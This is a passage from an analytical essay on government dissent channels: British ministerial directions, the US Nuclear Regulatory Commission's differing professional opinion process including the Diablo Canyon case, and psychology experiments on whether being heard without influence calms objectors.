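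Most of those 19 concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. Ministers had to spend quickly, and officials could not promise that the money would go where it should. A direction here records an uncertainty that both sides accept, which is hard to call an abuse. The Institute for Government (2021) still warned that directions should not become a habit. They had not become one at the Home Office, where Cowburn found only two since 1990.

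All these counts may be too low. In February 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, and the Treasury answered in March that it does not publish that information (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

A count of signed directions also leaves out the plans that ministers drop before a direction is needed, which defenders consider the main benefit. The Institute for Government says that ministers who hear that a plan may be poor value or unworkable "will normally decide to pursue other options". A minister who insists can expect the official's letter to appear in the newspapers and the Public Accounts Committee to ask about it. Riddell spoke of "a long period of vigorous argument" before any direction. If ministers usually back down during that period, the published letters cover only the few cases, including Rwanda, in which the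 prospect of publicity and scrutiny did not stop the minister.

This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the retreats. When an MP asked in 1999 how often permanent secretaries had formally dissented since 1979, the prime minister replied that the government kept no central record of dissenting notes unless they led to a direction (Hansard (1999)).

Without that number, a public record of three directions a year could mean that the threat of a direction usually works or that it never does. Suppose officials warn ministers 30 times a year that a plan will need a direction, and ministers drop or repair 27 of the plans and sign for three. The threat then works nine times in ten. But if officials are timid and raise the matter only three times, and ministers sign every time, the threat never works.

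There is some evidence that accounting officers are timid, and officials who rarely threaten to ask for a written direction cannot deter many bad plans. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) found that accounting officers had weaker incentives to protect value for money than to satisfy ministers day to day. They also seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers over new policies. Officials had worried about the charity Kids Company for more than a decade before they insisted on a direction in 2015.

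The threat should work best on a minister who fears looking careless with public money. Patel wanted to look determined to stop the boats, so she may not have much minded a published letter showing that she had pressed ahead despite official caution.

Publication may still influence officials. *Increasing Accountability*, a chapter on civil service reform, suggests that senior officials might push back harder against bad proposals if they expected someone to examine their advice later. Publication also lets outsiders compare warnings with results. In 2018 the education department's permanent secretary warned that ministers were rushing the introduction of T-levels, new technical qualifications for teenagers. The direction that followed was the first on grounds of feasibility. The courses began in 2020 with 1,029 students, and the government later postponed several more, as Stanley records.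 The permanent secretary's warning looks reasonable in hindsight, although the minister might say that starting small was better than delaying.

The Treasury could test the deterrence defence fairly easily. Its rules already advise accounting officers to talk to it before they finalise a request for a direction, so its staff should hear of many plans that ministers later drop or change. A yearly total of those conversations, with no names or details, would show how often a plan came close to needing a direction and how often a minister then signed. It would not show why the other ministers dropped or changed their plans, since they also do so because the money runs out or their colleagues object.

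## Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, has a more demanding procedure for handling dissent than the one Matthew Rycroft used to object to the Rwanda scheme. His objection required Priti Patel to sign a letter, but nobody had to check whether he was right. When an NRC employee formally disputes one of the agency's positions, a panel of other experts normally examines the objection, a senior manager must give a reasoned response, and the employee can appeal. If dissent channels fail mainly because their rules are weak, the NRC's should work noticeably better than the others.

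### The two routes

NRC staff can object before or after the agency settles its position. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can use the non-concurrence process, declining to agree to the document and explaining why, and managers respond. An employee can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO, against a position the agency has already adopted. An employee who loses a non-concurrence can raise the same concern as a DPO once the agency has issued the document.

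Under the NRC's (2023) directive on differing professional opinions, an employee normally talks to managers first, then files a form that identifies the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it, proposes alternatives and predicts what will happen if nothing changes. The employee can also suggest experts for the panel. A programme manager screens the form, ideally within 10 business days, and can reject it if the agency has already considered the issue and the employee has no significant new information. The manager may also bring the two sides together to seek a quick settlement.

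If the dispute is not settled, a panel takes over, normally with three members. One member comes from the employee's list, if the employee provided one. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel first tries to agree with the employee on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a question the employee did not ask. Its target is to report within 75 business days of its creation, including the time spent on the summary.

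The report is not binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and therefore judges a complaint about their own staff's work. An appeal usually goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. The 2023 targets were 135 business days for the first decision and 77 for an appeal. An employee who loses must still carry out any work that follows from the decision.

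Officials have to give written reasons at five points: when the programme manager rejects a filing, when the panel reports, when the office head decides, when the office head responds to an appeal, and when the executive director rules on it. The panel's report is probably the most useful, because the employee should get a copy. An office head who ignores the panel's advice then has to explain the decision to an employee who has read that advice. At the State Department, by contrast, an office with no power over the policy can write the only reply.

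When the case closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the whole file, with or without their name, but management decides whether to publish it. *NRC's Decision Making*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, points out that the employee's one nominee is always outnumbered on the panel. However, the other members need not be hostile, and a manager could easily dismiss a panel that the employee had picked.

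### Michael Peck and the faults at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon plant has two reactors on the central coast of California. Its design basis, the set of conditions it must withstand, includes a "safe shutdown earthquake", a level of ground shaking at which the equipment needed to shut the reactors down must still work. During construction, geologists identified the Hosgri fault nearby, and the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), re-analysed the design and modified it extensively. Another fault, the Shoreline, was discovered in 2008. In 2011 PG&E reported that three local faults could shake the plant significantly harder than the safe shutdown earthquake.

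NRC staff did not think this made the plant unsafe. The NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017), summarising a later petition, records that they treated the new earthquakes as a "lesser-included case" of the Hosgri earthquake, which PG&E had already studied. Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at the plant, thought this was the wrong comparison.

The disagreement is like one over a bridge with a legal limit of 30 tonnes. The owner once showed that the bridge could carry 50, but used a method that the authorities had not accepted for setting limits. The owner now learns that 40-tonne lorries might cross it. In this analogy, the staff's answer was roughly that 40 is less than 50, while Peck's was that the limit is still 30 and the owner must apply to change it.

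In his filing, *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the staff had not followed the NRC's own rules or the plant's licence. He wanted PG&E to apply for a licence amendment, and New Times, a local newspaper, reported that he wanted the plant closed in the meantime. According to a summary of his case in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, there was no immediate or significant safety issue, but running a plant outside its design basis erodes the margin of safety.

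Peck first filed a non-concurrence in 2012, which did not change the agency's position, and then filed his DPO on 19 July 2013. The programme manager sent it to Eric Leeds, the head of the office whose position Peck was disputing. Emails in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* show that, before the review panel was formed, Peck warned that one likely member belonged to the same division as a colleague who, he said, had largely shaped the agency's position and written most of its answer to his non-concurrence. Leeds's office chose a different expert from that division. Peck pointed out that this choice had the same problem, but seemed willing to accept it if the colleague stayed out of the review.

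He also told the programme manager that his DPO was "really not about seismic technical issues". He was assuming every earthquake calculation was correct. His complaint was about how the agency enforces a licence when new information contradicts it, and he said the same question could come up with flooding.

The target at the time was 120 days, but the first decision took 302. The agency granted four extensions, citing among other things a government shutdown, an illness, the holidays and the need for information from PG&E. The panel ruled against Peck, and Leeds issued his decision in May 2014. Peck appealed in June. Mark Satorius, the executive director, rejected the appeal on 9 September, almost 14 months after the original filing.

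By then the DPO was public. Peck had asked the agency to release it, according to Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014), but the agency normally waited until a case closed. The group obtained and posted the filing, the Associated Press reported on it, and Senator Barbara Boxer said she would hold a hearing. Emails the NRC later released show its staff preparing the whole file for publication while Satorius was still considering the appeal. Satorius wanted the file out as soon as possible after his decision, and it appeared the next morning. New Times' *Solid Ground* noted that a second report calling the plant safe came out within an hour.

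Publication gave Satorius some protection from criticism, because he could point to a panel, two decisions and a complete file. It also let anyone compare his reasons with Peck's, which the State Department's secrecy rules would have prevented. The leak probably made the agency move faster, but Peck had a right to ask for publication even without it.

Peck's objection changed nothing at the plant, which kept running without the licence amendment he wanted. Friends of the Earth asked for a formal hearing, but an NRC licensing board refused because the agency had not altered the terms of PG&E's licences, which Peck had argued it should do.

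In 2016 the NRC concluded that PG&E's new earthquake models had properly accounted for thrust faults, in which one block of rock rides up over another. An NRC review board later upheld that conclusion when other petitioners challenged it. Both decisions are reassuring about the predicted shaking but have little bearing on Peck's argument, since he had never disputed the calculations. The dispute was largely about what the licence required, so engineers who accepted every measurement could still disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* expressed little doubt that Peck's findings were correct.

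Six days after losing his appeal, Peck wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. He was still explaining his case in public, so the hearing had not quietened him, but his remark could be taken as a sign that the process had mollified him, which would fit the view that dissent channels are safety valves. The California Public Utilities Commission has also proposed him for the state committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon.

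### Seven engineers who petitioned their own agency

On 30 January 2012, one of the three power connections from the switchyard to a reactor at the Byron plant in Illinois broke loose and fell to the ground. Nuclear plants use three-phase power, in which three wires share the load. When one fails, known as an "open phase", the other two can keep supplying unbalanced power that damages motors or makes them trip. Many plants had no reliable way to detect this. The Byron reactor shut down automatically, but both backup power systems failed together, and a technician had to open breakers by hand, according to The Regulatory Review's *NRC Staff Push Agency to Address Escalating Safety Concerns*. Similar failures had occurred in Canada, Sweden and Britain.

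In February 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency about the fault, using a procedure open to any member of the public. Lochbaum wrote in *Update on the NRC Seven* (2016) that the fault affected every operating American plant except Seabrook in New Hampshire. The engineers wanted the agency to resolve the problem immediately or shut the plants down, The News Courier reported in *NRC accepts open phase petition, declines immediate action request* (2016). In March the agency agreed to consider the petition but declined to act at once.

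The most likely reason the engineers went outside the usual routes is that a DPO disputes a position the agency has taken, and they wanted the agency to order companies to act. If the agency already agreed that open phases were a problem and was just slow to deal with them, they had no obvious position to dispute. A petition is also public from the start, while the agency keeps DPO papers restricted until a case closes. These reasons are inferred from the two procedures, and the engineers may have had others.

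In May 2016 NRC staff told an internal review committee that they planned to enforce existing requirements, which was close to what the engineers had asked for. But the agency had known about the fault for four years by then, so the staff might have planned this without the petition. The NRC denied the request for orders in December 2017, 22 months after the engineers filed it (NRC, 2017). A month later it corrected the decision, which had counted two faulty transformers at a plant instead of one, but left the denial in place.

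The petition therefore did no better than Peck's DPO on its main demand, and it took longer. It is also weak evidence against deflection, because seven people who could use one of the most elaborate dissent procedures in government still objected in public.

### What the record shows

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that staff used the two routes about 10 times a year or fewer, while the agency made thousands of decisions. Use may once have been higher, since an NRC chart of non-concurrences alone from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that runs up to 25 a year. As with the Dissent Channel under Reagan, a decline could mean that people disagreed less or that they were more afraid to say so.

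There seems to be no up-to-date public tally of how many objectors won. Even a careful count of published cases would probably understate their success, because the clearest wins can leave little public evidence. If an office head completely agrees with a DPO, the 2023 rules let the two sides settle without a panel. The employee then withdraws the filing, and the agency keeps the file for internal use.

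Three engineers won a partial victory in a case that became public. They argued that the NRC was licensing new nuclear fuel facilities without getting all the safety information it needed, in particular from a company that wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant. They lost, and appealed in November 2006. In January 2008 Luis Reyes, then the executive director, also ruled against them, but he told staff to review their licensing guidance and revise it where appropriate. He asked for similar work on the inspection required before such a plant opens. Guidance is not binding law, but companies use it to decide what to put in an application, so the objection could still affect licensing decisions.

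One of the three, Melanie Galloway, was an acting deputy division director by the time Reyes replied, and in 2014 she was among the senior officials copied on emails about Peck's appeal. She fared much better than Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Canberra, though one career is weak evidence about reprisals in general.

Panels may uphold few objections partly because they ask only whether the original decision was reasonable. In 2008 an employee argued that a company had broken the rules by leaving a document out of its answer to the NRC, and that two internal boards had been wrong to excuse it. The panel found that the boards had "reasonably decided" the matter. Satorius, who then ran the agency's Midwestern office, agreed. Reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions, so a panel that applies only this test will leave some mistakes in place.

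Delay has been a persistent problem. The three engineers waited almost 14 months for the answer to their appeal. The first decision on another DPO, which disputed how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, took from October 2008 to late May 2009, according to NRC document lists.

The NRC has reviewed the system repeatedly. In December 1989 it appointed a panel that surveyed employees and interviewed people who had filed objections. The NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the system next, in its *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. In 2001 the NRC set up another panel, this time with a member from the staff union, which proposed a revised procedure. In 2018 the agency produced a study of reprisal and of the "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns. A 2019 NRC review collected the most common staff complaints and recommended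 changes, some of which went into the 2023 rules.

In these reviews, the agency kept asking staff what was wrong and changed the procedure in response, which can be read in its favour. But it was still studying reprisals almost 30 years after the first survey, so written protections had evidently not resolved concerns about them. The 2023 rules let an employee file through a manager who keeps the employee's name confidential, which suggests that not everyone trusts the process.

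### The 2026 revision

Both routes survived the agency's reorganisation but became much faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on its schedules in proportion to the dissent's importance for safety. An executive order from President Trump then demanded a broader overhaul. *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from the non-governmental Nuclear Innovation Alliance, came out of a workshop where one of the four sessions dealt partly with improving the DPO process.

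In March 2026 the agency cut its target for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO) from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which had typically taken 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days. King said that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody wanted to spend years on them.

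This speed is more feasible than it sounds. King explained that reviewers used to handle dissents on top of their normal work and would now do nothing else until they finished. A panel member who spent one day a week on a case would have worked on it for only 15 days under the old allowance of 75 business days. But full-time reviewers cannot make a company answer questions faster, and waiting for PG&E was one of the main reasons Peck's case ran late.

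The new screening tool is more worrying. It ranks each objection by its importance for safety before the review begins, and the agency gives more resources to those that rank higher. That makes sense for disputes about office procedure, but many serious dissents claim that the agency has underestimated a risk, and screeners who share the agency's estimate will rank them too low. Peck's objection would probably have ranked low because he reported no immediate danger.

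The agency also planned to move the programme from its Office of Enforcement to a new office that oversees operating reactors, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*. The new office would therefore manage the channel through which staff object to many of its own decisions, including decisions like the one Peck disputed.

By September 2026 the reorganisation was complete, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter was from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on two panels that control the agency's budget. They asked for every non-concurrence and DPO about the changes made to 47 regulations under the executive order, with management's responses. A full answer would show whether staff still felt able to object to a programme the president had ordered.

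### Why a technical question may be easier to reopen

Technical disputes are easier to resolve in some ways. The two sides usually accept the same rules and much of the same evidence, so an outside panel can say that one of them has made a mistake. A manager who revises licensing guidance does not break a promise to voters, and can often concede part of an argument, as Reyes did. Three experts from another office could not have settled the dispute over the Vietnam War for Lyndon Johnson, because it depended partly on what the country should be willing to lose.

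The consequences of agreeing seem to matter at least as much as whether the question is technical. The agency could give the three engineers something useful by rewriting some guidance. If Leeds had accepted Peck's argument, he would have had a reason to stop two reactors and to ask the same question about other plants. The seven engineers asked for a remedy that could, in the extreme case, have closed nearly every nuclear plant in the country. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *NRC Staff Raises Alarm on Widespread Nuclear Plant Design Flaw* compared a year without those plants to turning on 144 coal plants.

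A correct technical objection can also fail because the decision rests on something else. The Energy Department's experts were right in the highly technical dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, but the Bush administration's case for war did not depend on the tubes.

Many questions at the NRC mix engineering with a choice about how much risk to accept. When staff proposed cutting back routine reactor inspections, the NRC recorded a non-concurrence about the criteria for deciding which inspection findings are more than minor. Herrera (2026) reported in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners had approved the changes, including the new criteria, to gain the efficiency Congress had asked for. A review panel could tell the commissioners if someone had miscalculated the possible consequences of a missed finding, but it would have no special authority to say how many missed findings are worth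 accepting for a cheaper inspection.

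## Experiments on being heard without influence

Michael Peck and the British diplomats who wrote about Gaza kept protesting after their employers had heard them out, but nobody knows what they would have done if no one had listened. Psychologists can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets to speak.

### Speaking after the decision is final

Most of this research builds on work in the 1970s by the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. They distinguished decision control, which is power over the result, from process control, which is the ability to present evidence and arguments to the decision-maker. A litigant before a judge has only process control, and so does a diplomat who files a dissent. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it improved their chances of winning. If they were right, people should place no value on speaking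 when it cannot affect the result.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 on 179 undergraduates, who had to meet a work target set by an experimenter. One group had no say. A second group heard a demanding provisional target, gave their opinions and then got an easier one. The experimenter told a third group that the target was final, and only then invited their comments. He listened and calmly repeated the target.

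The second group rated the procedure fairest. But the third group also rated it fairer than the group with no say did, according to MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), a review of research on fair procedure. Lind and his colleagues concluded that a chance to speak makes a procedure seem fairer "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision".

The students in the third group may have been right about the fairness, since an experimenter who asks for comments is at least more polite than one who doesn't. But they also felt they had more control than the silent group did, although they had none. Lind and his colleagues expected the effect to be even more common where a decision-maker hides that comments won't affect the decision. The fisheries biologist would be in that position if her minister had already promised the quota to the ports and nobody had told her.

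The feeling of control explained only part of the effect. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler attribute much of the rest to status, because a respectful hearing shows people that the group and its leaders value them. On this view, dissenters can gain a real benefit from being heard even when their objection is rejected, though that benefit is unrelated to the policy.

Apparent influence still made a procedure seem fairer in *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990), which put 104 students through a simulated performance appraisal and varied how much influence their comments seemed to have and how respectfully the appraiser treated them. Respectful treatment also made the procedure seem fairer. Menke did not find that students with little apparent influence wrote a different sort of comment. If people who expect to lose merely vent, as a simple version of Coser's theory suggests, those students should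 have written more about their feelings and less about the result. With only about 26 students in each condition, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

A 1999 study by Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind fits Coser better. Before a decision, participants preferred the procedure most likely to get them the best result. Afterwards, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. That resembles the change of aim Coser described, from fixing a problem to feeling better about it. MacCoun suspects that people were partly coming to accept what they could no longer change. Tyler and his colleagues think the later judgment was sounder because it came from experience, while the earlier one reflected a common but mistaken belief that people care mainly about their own gains.

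### How a hearing protects the person who decides

MacCoun calls fair procedure a double-edged sword because it helps people with conflicting interests live together but also gives those in charge an easy way to make losers accept their losses. The sociologist Erving Goffman described the second use in 1952 with a term from confidence tricksters. After a swindle, one of the gang might stay behind to "cool the mark out", or help the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same job.

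One of MacCoun's collaborators watched a judge let a plaintiff tell her story after the lawyers in her injury case had agreed on a settlement. Her lawyer feared that she would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement. She could have refused it, however, so she had more power than a dissenting diplomat has.

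Being heard can also make people more forgiving of a biased decision-maker. In the second of two experiments in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), the experimenter sometimes expressed a bias in favour of another participant. Participants who had been refused a say reacted worse when they knew about the bias, but those who had been given one did not. This resembles the charge that dissent channels protect decision-makers from outside criticism, except that here having a say softened the objectors' own reactions.

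Being heard can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, by Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, reports an economic experiment in which some subordinates could state their opinion before an authority made a decision. Those subordinates treated the authority more kindly afterwards than the others did, whatever the decision.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedure mattered more to people when the outcome was bad. They also noted that procedure mainly affects what people think of the institution, while satisfaction with the decision depends more on the decision itself. A diplomat whose dissent has failed may therefore think better of the Secretary without thinking better of the policy. If so, a hearing would do more to prevent protests that come from resentment of the Secretary than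 those that come from horror at the policy.

According to Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, a decision-maker also seems fairer when they justify a decision, whether or not the people affected had a say. So a careful reply from the State Department's Policy Planning Staff could soothe a dissenter even if nobody had considered changing the policy. It could also soothe the dissenter for a better reason, by persuading them that the policy was right.

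### When consultation backfires

Robert Folger first found the opposite result in a 1977 experiment on underpaid workers. He varied whether they could tell the person setting their pay what they thought was fair, and whether the pay stayed low or improved over time. Having a say did not always help, and sometimes it made people more dissatisfied. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. People who ask for more and get nothing can resent the refusal as well as the low pay.

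Folger and three colleagues reported in 1979 that having a say made workers more content with unfair pay, but the effect was less reliable once they learned that a fellow worker also thought the pay was unfair. This may matter for dissent channels, because an officer who files alone and gets a courteous refusal may wonder whether the Secretary was right, while each of the 23 people who signed the Kabul cable knew that 22 colleagues agreed with them.

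Other researchers have studied "pseudo voice", in which a manager asks for opinions without meaning to consider them. An operator in a textile printing factory told an interviewer that "it's already been agreed upon before they even ask your opinion". Researchers tried to measure the effects of pseudo voice with a survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Of the 325 employees invited, 137 replied, nearly all of them women. They used seven-point scales to rate how much opportunity they had to speak, how far their manager disregarded what they said, how often they spoke up and how much conflict their team had.

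Employees who had more opportunity to speak up generally did so more, but the increase was smaller when they thought their manager disregarded them. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict. The researchers concluded that employees who realize a consultation is a sham speak up less and get into more conflict.

The survey found that disregard removed most of the benefit of consultation, but not that a sham is worse than no consultation at all. Its coefficients imply that employees whose managers were one standard deviation more dismissive than average would still speak up slightly more with an opportunity to give input than without one. Few employees reported an obvious sham, since the average rating for disregard was only 2.08 out of 7. Because employees answered all the questions at one time, the conflict may also have come first and made them reluctant to speak.

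The survey offers a little evidence that shams can go unnoticed. Fourteen managers rated their own disregard at 2.50, somewhat higher than their employees rated it. This fits Lind's warning about concealed decisions, but the sample is small and the managers may have read the scale differently.

### What separates calm from anger

Honesty could explain part of the difference. The experimenter in 1990 told the third group plainly that their comments would change nothing, whereas pseudo voice involves pretending that they might. People may more easily forgive an official who says "I have decided, but I want to hear your objection" than one who pretends to be undecided. If so, an organisation would do better to admit when a decision is closed. However, this inference rests on comparing very different studies, and an experiment that varied only honesty would test it better.

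Repetition probably matters too. The students in 1990 spoke only once, so they could not learn from experience that speaking was useless. Officials can see what happens to one dissent after another. In 1984 the members of the Sages' Group, inside the State Department's Open Forum, could look back on more than a decade of replies, and they were angry. A channel that achieves little might therefore calm new officials but irritate those who have watched it for years.

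A hearing also has less effect on people who already know what they think of the person in charge. According to MacCoun, Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind found in 1998 that having a say mattered most when participants did not know whether they could trust the authority. Those participants apparently took the hearing as a sign of trustworthiness because they had no other information. By March 2025 USAID's staff already knew a lot about Marco Rubio, so a polite meeting with him would probably not have reassured many of them.

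Moral conviction also limits the effect of a fair procedure. Linda Skitka and David Houston asked people to judge a verdict in a criminal case. A fair trial made the verdict seem fairer when the evidence was ambiguous. But people who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. In 2002 Skitka found that deeply held moral beliefs were a better predictor of whether people would accept court or legislative decisions than their views of the procedure were.

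This suggests that a dissent channel should calm a dispute over housing allowances more easily than one over a massacre. MacCoun is not entirely convinced, because litigants respond to fair treatment even when they lose, and he doubts that people care more about such abstract principles than litigants care about winning their own cases.

Loyalty to a group makes people more responsive to fair treatment by its leaders. In a 1996 study by Huo and others of union members in conflict with their supervisors, fair treatment made most people readier to accept the supervisor's decision. The exceptions were people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Career diplomats usually identify strongly with their service, so a sign that it still values them could make them unusually willing to accept its decisions. Staff whose agency is about to close have less reason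 to care what its leaders think of them.

### Protest and obedience in Milgram's laboratory

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the best-known evidence that people can object to an order and still obey it. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the man was an accomplice. In the first published version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Many of them had trembled, argued or asked to stop.

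In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram wrote that protest could be the first step towards refusing, or a valve that let a participant release tension and carry on. A participant who said aloud that the shocks were wrong could see himself as a decent man, and by pressing the next switch he avoided a break with the experimenter. The protest eased the strain that might otherwise have made him stop. Coser's release of tension is similar, but Milgram added that it could help a person do something he thought was wrong.

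Milgram kept audio recordings, and later researchers have used them to examine what participants said and when. In 1995, Andre Modigliani and François Rochat analysed one version of the experiment and found that participants who began to resist early were more likely to end up refusing. In a 2015 paper, Matthew Hollander studied 117 recordings and found that obedient and defiant participants resisted in many of the same ways, such as hesitating or drawing attention to the man's pain. The defiant ones were much more likely to say outright that they would not go on.

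These findings fit Milgram's first role for protest better than his second. If objecting mostly relieved strain, early objectors should have found it easier to continue, and they did not. But the comparison has the same flaw as comparing diplomats who file dissents with those who don't. The people who objected early were probably already the most upset, and protest might have kept some of them going longer than they would have gone in silence. Testing that would require an experiment that let some participants object and prevented others.

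Some participants may not have needed relief. Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined the post-session interviews and reported in 2017 that obedient participants often explained their obedience by saying they had not believed the man was really being harmed. They may have said this to excuse themselves. If they meant it, they obeyed because they trusted the experimenter, and protesting contributed little to their obedience.

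The form of an objection seems to matter more than its volume. In 2008, Dominic Packer compared eight versions of Milgram's experiment and found that people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the man supposedly receiving the shocks first demanded to be let out. His cries of pain grew louder after that, but refusals did not peak again in the same way. The demand may have given participants a clear reason to refuse, because he had a right to leave. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, participants who refused to continue were more likely to have talked about their own responsibility.

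A written direction like the one Priti Patel signed moves responsibility from the official to the minister by design. That may be proper in a democracy, but if Milgram and Burger are right, it also weakens one of the thoughts that lead people to refuse, that they are responsible for what they do. A permanent secretary has better grounds for complying than Milgram's participants did, because the minister answers to Parliament and the courts can stop an unlawful order.

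### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The experiments so far concern how speaking affects the speaker. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers studied how it affects listeners. They compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. In the three versions of the devil's advocate role, the other members either did not know the advocate's real view, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate believed it.

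The sincere dissenter prompted the group to produce more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates did. An advocate had less effect once everyone knew the argument was assigned, even if the advocate believed it. In a related paper from the same year, Nemeth and others found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

The White House called George Ball a devil's advocate, although he believed what he argued. If the experiment carries over, calling a sincere objector a devil's advocate weakens him even when his listeners know he is sincere. Perhaps people treat an assigned argument as an exercise, which they can answer without wondering whether they are wrong. However, Lyndon Johnson argued with Ball's memoranda page by page, and the small group of strangers in the laboratory was not running a war or defending earlier decisions.

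Assigning someone to criticize a proposal can help a group. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that relied on an expert's unchallenged advice. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) made a more realistic comparison by studying employees and managers instead of students. Groups whose members really disagreed looked at evidence on both sides more evenly. Having a devil's advocate also made groups more even-handed, but to a lesser extent.

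An organisation with no sincere objectors, or none who dare to speak, may gain something by appointing someone to object. The Foreign Office's challenge boards on Gaza were unusual because the department asked staff to criticise a policy that hundreds of their colleagues already opposed. Recording the points without names protected the critics, but it also made it hard for readers of the notes to tell which criticisms were sincere and which were made only for the exercise.

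### From students to officials

In reply to the usual complaint that students doing short tasks have little to lose, MacCoun says the basic effect of fair procedure has also been found among litigants, taxpayers, employees and people stopped by the police, in many countries. A meta-analysis of 190 studies first reported a significant difference between laboratory and field results, but that finding was a statistical error. In one study of civil cases, lawyers, despite their experience, gave more weight to how the process had treated them than to the money, as did their clients.

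It is less certain that fair treatment changes what people do. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about their dealings with the police and courts. Trust in the authorities and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted a decision (coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32) much better than whether they complied with it (0.12 and 0.06).

Two field studies come closer to the deflection claim. In 2000, Lind and three colleagues interviewed 996 people who had been dismissed or laid off. How their employers had treated them at the end predicted whether they sued better than any other factor, including the amount they could expect to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that the poor treatment led to the lawsuits and not the reverse. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by being honest and respectful. Decent treatment seems to have kept some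 people from suing even though they had a great deal at stake.

The other study is a randomised trial in Indian garment factories, published by Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham in 2022. Just after a disappointing pay rise, they invited randomly chosen workers to complete an anonymous survey about their jobs, supervisors and working conditions. Those workers were then less likely to quit or miss work, and the effect was largest among the most disappointed. The survey did not change the pay rise. The trial is probably the best evidence that giving people a say can make them less likely to quit, even when they don't get what they wanted.

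In the 1980s, a New Jersey court programme tried to reduce the number of trials by requiring arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000. The trial rate hardly changed, because few cases had gone to trial anyway, but the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent. Litigants told researchers that they most wanted to tell their side of the story. The programme mostly attracted people who would otherwise have settled privately. A dissent channel may similarly attract officials who would otherwise have said nothing, an effect its defenders might welcome.

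None of these people closely resembled a diplomat objecting to a policy. The dismissed workers and the garment workers had grievances about their own treatment, so respect was part of what they were asking for. A diplomat who files a dissent about Bosnia is asking on behalf of other people, and courtesy to the diplomat does not help them. Most of the experiments also did not involve fear. An officer may stop objecting because he is frightened, not because he is content, while a student risks nothing by criticising a work target.

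Evidence about what happens to people after they speak up at work is also thin. Researchers have studied employee voice for 50 years but have only recently focused on its consequences, Nieberle and Fladerer write in *Voice Echoes*. Danielle King, Ann Marie Ryan and Linn Van Dyne (2019) found that employees were more willing to speak up again if a manager explained the rejection of their idea sensitively. A good refusal may therefore keep people talking inside the organisation. Managers would consider that healthy, but critics would call it deflection if it kept employees from going public.

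The experiments were also more personal than most dissent channels. In the 1990 experiment, the man who set the target listened to the students himself. A written reply from the State Department's Policy Planning Staff is a weaker sign of respect. If the findings apply to the State Department, a reply from Secretary of State Antony Blinken himself was more likely than one from the staff to calm a dissenter whose objection he had rejected.
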